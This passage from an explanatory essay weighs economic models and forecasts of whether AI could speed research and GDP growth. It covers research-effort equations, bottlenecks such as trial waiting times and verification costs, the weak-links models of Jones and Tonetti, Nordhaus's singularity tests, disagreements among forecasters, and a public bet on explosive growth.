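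The form of the equation is a bigger problem. Bloom and colleagues fitted it to a period in which US research effort rose about 23-fold, and it may not hold for a ten-million-fold increase. MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss an alternative, suggested by the economist Philip Trammell, in which growth depends on the logarithm of research effort. Extra researchers then add less and less because they run out of work they can do in parallel. Even if ideas never got harder to find, ten million times the effort would raise TFP growth only from 1.5% to 19.6% a year. That would still produce a century's progress in a decade, but only if ideas got no more than slightly harder to find. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that the case for such a speed-up would no longer be clear.

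Research also needs laboratories, equipment and physical work. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for this by giving thinking a weight of 0.7 and physical inputs 0.3. If physical inputs stay fixed, the initial jump rises from 21.5-fold to about 80-fold, and the required growth rises from 40% to 57% a year. The total comes to roughly 7,400 times the original effort, still far below ten million. But this version assumes that enough extra thinking can make up for any shortage of equipment, which is false if some experiments have to be run.

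### Steps that take as long as before

Suppose a project takes ten years: eight of analysis, design and writing, and two of waiting for trial results. If AI speeds up the eight years of work tenfold and the wait stays the same, the whole project goes 3.6 times faster. A hundredfold speedup makes it 4.8 times faster. Even if AI cut the eight years to nothing, the project would still take two years, so it can't go more than five times faster. Finishing a project ten times faster requires eliminating at least 90% of its original time.

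The maximum gain in research output varies by field. EconoTimes' *AI's Economic Impact May Turn on Two Capability Thresholds* describes scenarios by the economist Alex Imas and co-authors in which AI takes over nonphysical research work, doubling output in some sciences and raising it 15-fold in computer science and statistics. By a simple calculation, a doubling implies that AI could take over half of the work, and a 15-fold gain implies about 93%.

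Frey's "verification tax" works the same way. If checking takes a fifth of the original time, the work can go at most five times faster. This is one reason he expects AI to raise productivity growth less than computers did. The best reply is that machines can do some of the checking too, as they did for this year's mathematical proofs, although confirming that a drug is safe still requires people to take it.

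A better reply to the argument about waiting times is that they limit how fast a single project can finish, not how many projects can run at once. Given enough money and patients, running ten times as many trials would produce results ten times as often, even if each trial took as long as before. But a trial that builds on earlier results would still have to wait for them.

MacAskill and Moorhouse add that AI could choose better experiments, reuse old data and replace some experiments with simulations. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold program, for example, has predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that experimental methods would have needed 80 years to produce what AlphaFold did in one year. But biologists still need experiments to find out much of what a protein does.

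Some delays come from rules rather than nature. In 2020, a committee of the US Food and Drug Administration didn't meet to consider the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine until almost a month after the trial results were announced, partly because the agency has to give 15 days' notice of such meetings. AI can't shorten delays like this, but governments could by changing the rules.

### Weak links

Charles Jones, who devised the equation, has become one of the main advocates of the view that bottlenecks will slow the effects of AI. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he argues that growth will accelerate only once machines have taken over the vast majority of "weak links", the essential tasks that hold back everything else. For example, computers can invert matrices quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

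Jones and Tonetti calculate what would happen if AI did some of the economy's tasks in unlimited quantity, at no cost. If those tasks now account for a share s of GDP, output is multiplied by

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

where σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. At σ = 0, there is no substitution at all. At σ = 1, a free and unlimited supply of a single task would make output infinite. The table shows the increase in GDP for two groups of tasks.

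| σ | Software (2% of GDP) | All cognitive work (one-third of GDP) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |

Jones and Tonetti prefer σ = 0.3, for which they report a slightly lower figure of 18% for cognitive work. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* gives the similar example of an economy that produces only opinion pieces and buildings. Writing the pieces 100 times faster may only double the size of the economy.

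The formula behind these gains keeps the output of the remaining tasks fixed, so it leaves out anything that the people who used to do the automated work could produce in those tasks. If they all moved to the remaining tasks and were as productive as the people already there, GDP would rise by 78% instead of 19%. That is an upper limit, since many accountants, for example, would be less productive than existing electricians if they switched to that work. But it shows that the choice of 0.3 isn't the only reason the gains look small.

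Jones and Tonetti also simulate the future with a model in which AI gradually automates both production and research. If machines keep improving at the rate seen across private business, growth rises from 2% a year to about 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are only 13% higher than they would have been at constant growth. If machines everywhere improve as fast as in the computer industry, growth reaches almost 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

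Growth therefore accelerates in both versions, in the strict sense. The slower one even leads to an enormous break eventually. In this model, a number called Φ measures how strongly extra output leads to more ideas and automation, and so to still more output. If Φ is below 1, growth in output per person settles at

Φ × n/(1 − Φ)

where n is population growth. For private business Φ is 0.95, so with population growing by 1% a year, output per person would eventually grow by 19% a year. A Φ of 0.90 would give 9%, and above 1, growth explodes. Jones and Tonetti can't measure Φ precisely enough to tell these cases apart, partly because they asked ChatGPT to estimate which tasks machines had taken over in each period. They call this measurement "heroic". If a few percent of tasks could never be automated, growth would instead rise for decades and then fall to about 0.5% a year, the rate at which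 the model assumes people improve at their work.

Others expect much faster growth. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a reply to Jones and Tonetti, predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040 because its author expects automation to come sooner. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* describes a model in which growth may exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks, which surprised the researchers who built it. The contrast with Jones and Tonetti is smaller than it looks, because a growth rate also depends on how quickly a gain arrives. A one-off gain of 66% amounts to growth of 20% a year if it arrives in less than three years, but only 2% a year if it takes 25.

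### Signs of an approaching singularity

Nordhaus tested whether an economic singularity was approaching by looking for trends that should appear beforehand. If information technology were taking over the economy, productivity growth should be rising, capital should be earning a growing share of income, and computers and software should make up a growing share of capital. When he examined US data in the 2010s, most of his tests were negative. The trends that pointed toward a singularity were moving so slowly that it would still be many decades away.

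The signs are still mixed. US productivity growth has picked up since the 2010s but is still slower than during the computer boom. Capital's share of income in private business rose from 33% in 2000 to 42% in 2023, according to Jones and Tonetti. At that pace, it would reach 100% in about 150 more years.

However, Nordhaus's tests could miss an acceleration. In one of Jones and Tonetti's fast scenarios, growth rises to nearly 10% a year while capital's share of income stays near 37%, because automation raises that share while cheaper machines lower it. An acceleration that began inside a few AI companies would also appear late in national statistics. The tests are good evidence that no economy-wide explosion in growth was under way when Nordhaus wrote, but weak evidence about the 2030s.

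### Why forecasts differ

Forecasts of how much AI will add to yearly growth over the next decade range from 0.1% to 30%, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026). Two of the lower forecasts use the same formula, which multiplies four numbers to estimate the ten-year gain in TFP. The economist Daron Acemoglu used it in 2024, and Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel repeated the calculation with their own numbers. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares the two estimates.

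| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP from tasks AI could affect | 20% | 60% |
| Share of those tasks worth automating | 23% | 50% |
| Average cost saving | 27% | 40% |
| Labor's share of value added | 53.5% | 57% |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% |

None of the inputs differs by more than a factor of three, but the differences multiply to a tenfold gap. The MIT Stone Center also cites a 2026 model by Anton Korinek and colleagues, who put the gain by 2030 at 0.7%, 3.1% or 13.4%, depending on the scenario.

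The formula adds up savings on existing tasks, so it leaves out any effects of AI inventing new products or speeding up research. Acemoglu may be right that AI will save companies little money over the decade but wrong about technological change. His first two inputs also depend on what AI can do, and it can do much more now than in 2024.

Forecasts from people who work in AI are far higher. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that AI could push growth to about 10–15% a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that growth could reach 30% or more. The Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas has suggested planning for an economy that doubles during the 2030s, perhaps more than once.

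In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) consider growth above 10% in the next 10 to 15 years extremely unlikely and suggest 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline. They recommend first asking how much richer people will be in 15 years. Being twice as rich by then requires growth of 4.7% a year, while Amodei's range would make the economy roughly four to eight times as large. Sustained growth of 4–5% would itself be a break by the standard used here, so even these sceptics expect AI to do more than extend the trend.

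Moll and Imas give five assumptions that they think must all hold for growth to reach double digits soon:

- AI automates work quickly and throughout the economy.
- People keep spending heavily on what AI automates, instead of shifting to goods and services that still need people or scarce materials.
- Someone buys the extra output, and companies invest enough to produce it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much of the gain.
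- AI automates research, and technology advances explosively.

The last assumption may not be necessary. In the earlier example of a fully automated economy, capital grew by 11% a year without further invention when each dollar of it produced 80 cents of output. The first two are harder to do without. If automated goods get cheaper and people spend the savings on home care and restaurant meals, growth depends on how quickly those services improve.

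Economists and AI researchers may also start with different views of what growth is normal. Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) suggests that these starting beliefs may explain their disagreement better than their beliefs about AI do. Someone who starts from 150 years of steady US growth will want strong evidence for a break from that trend, but a large acceleration has happened before if you look at the past 10,000 years, as Besiroglu does.

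### Invention and GDP

Several of these disagreements are about GDP rather than invention. Moll and Imas expect AI's abilities to keep growing explosively, but doubt that this will soon produce double-digit economic growth. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that technology could make a century's worth of progress in a decade even if medicine and particle physics stood still, as long as fields like mathematics and computer science advanced fast enough. They admit that GDP may not follow because of Baumol's cost disease, in which sectors that quickly become more productive can shrink as a share of the economy. American farming, for example, became far more productive after 1900 and now makes up less than 1% of GDP.

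AI's effect on invention depends on whether λ exceeds β, how many experiments simulations can replace, and whether AI can keep improving itself. How easily people can substitute one good for another, how much they spend on automated goods, and how quickly companies adopt AI mainly affect GDP. Frey's verification tax affects both invention and GDP, because researchers and office workers have to check what AI produces.

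In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. But they argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on changes in people and organizations than on those abilities. They also see a "growing chasm" between how well AI performs on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Factories took decades to reorganize around electric motors, which supports the point about organizations. The best reply is that new companies can build themselves around AI from the start and take customers from slower rivals. That should happen faster in software than in hospitals or electricity grids, where regulators and existing buildings also limit the pace.

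Moll has bet on his view of GDP. He and Andrew Ho staked $240,000 against $60,000 from MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen, on terms set out in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026). MacAskill's side wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, US GDP per person is at least 15% above the highest level reached a year or more earlier. At these odds, their side of the bet is worth taking for anyone who thinks the chance of this is above 20%. Moll's side would win even if growth reached 10% a year, so the bet can't show whether his baseline of 4–5% is right. It also wouldn't settle the dispute about invention, because MacAskill's side would still lose if AI produced a century's worth of inventions by 2033 but businesses had barely begun to use them.
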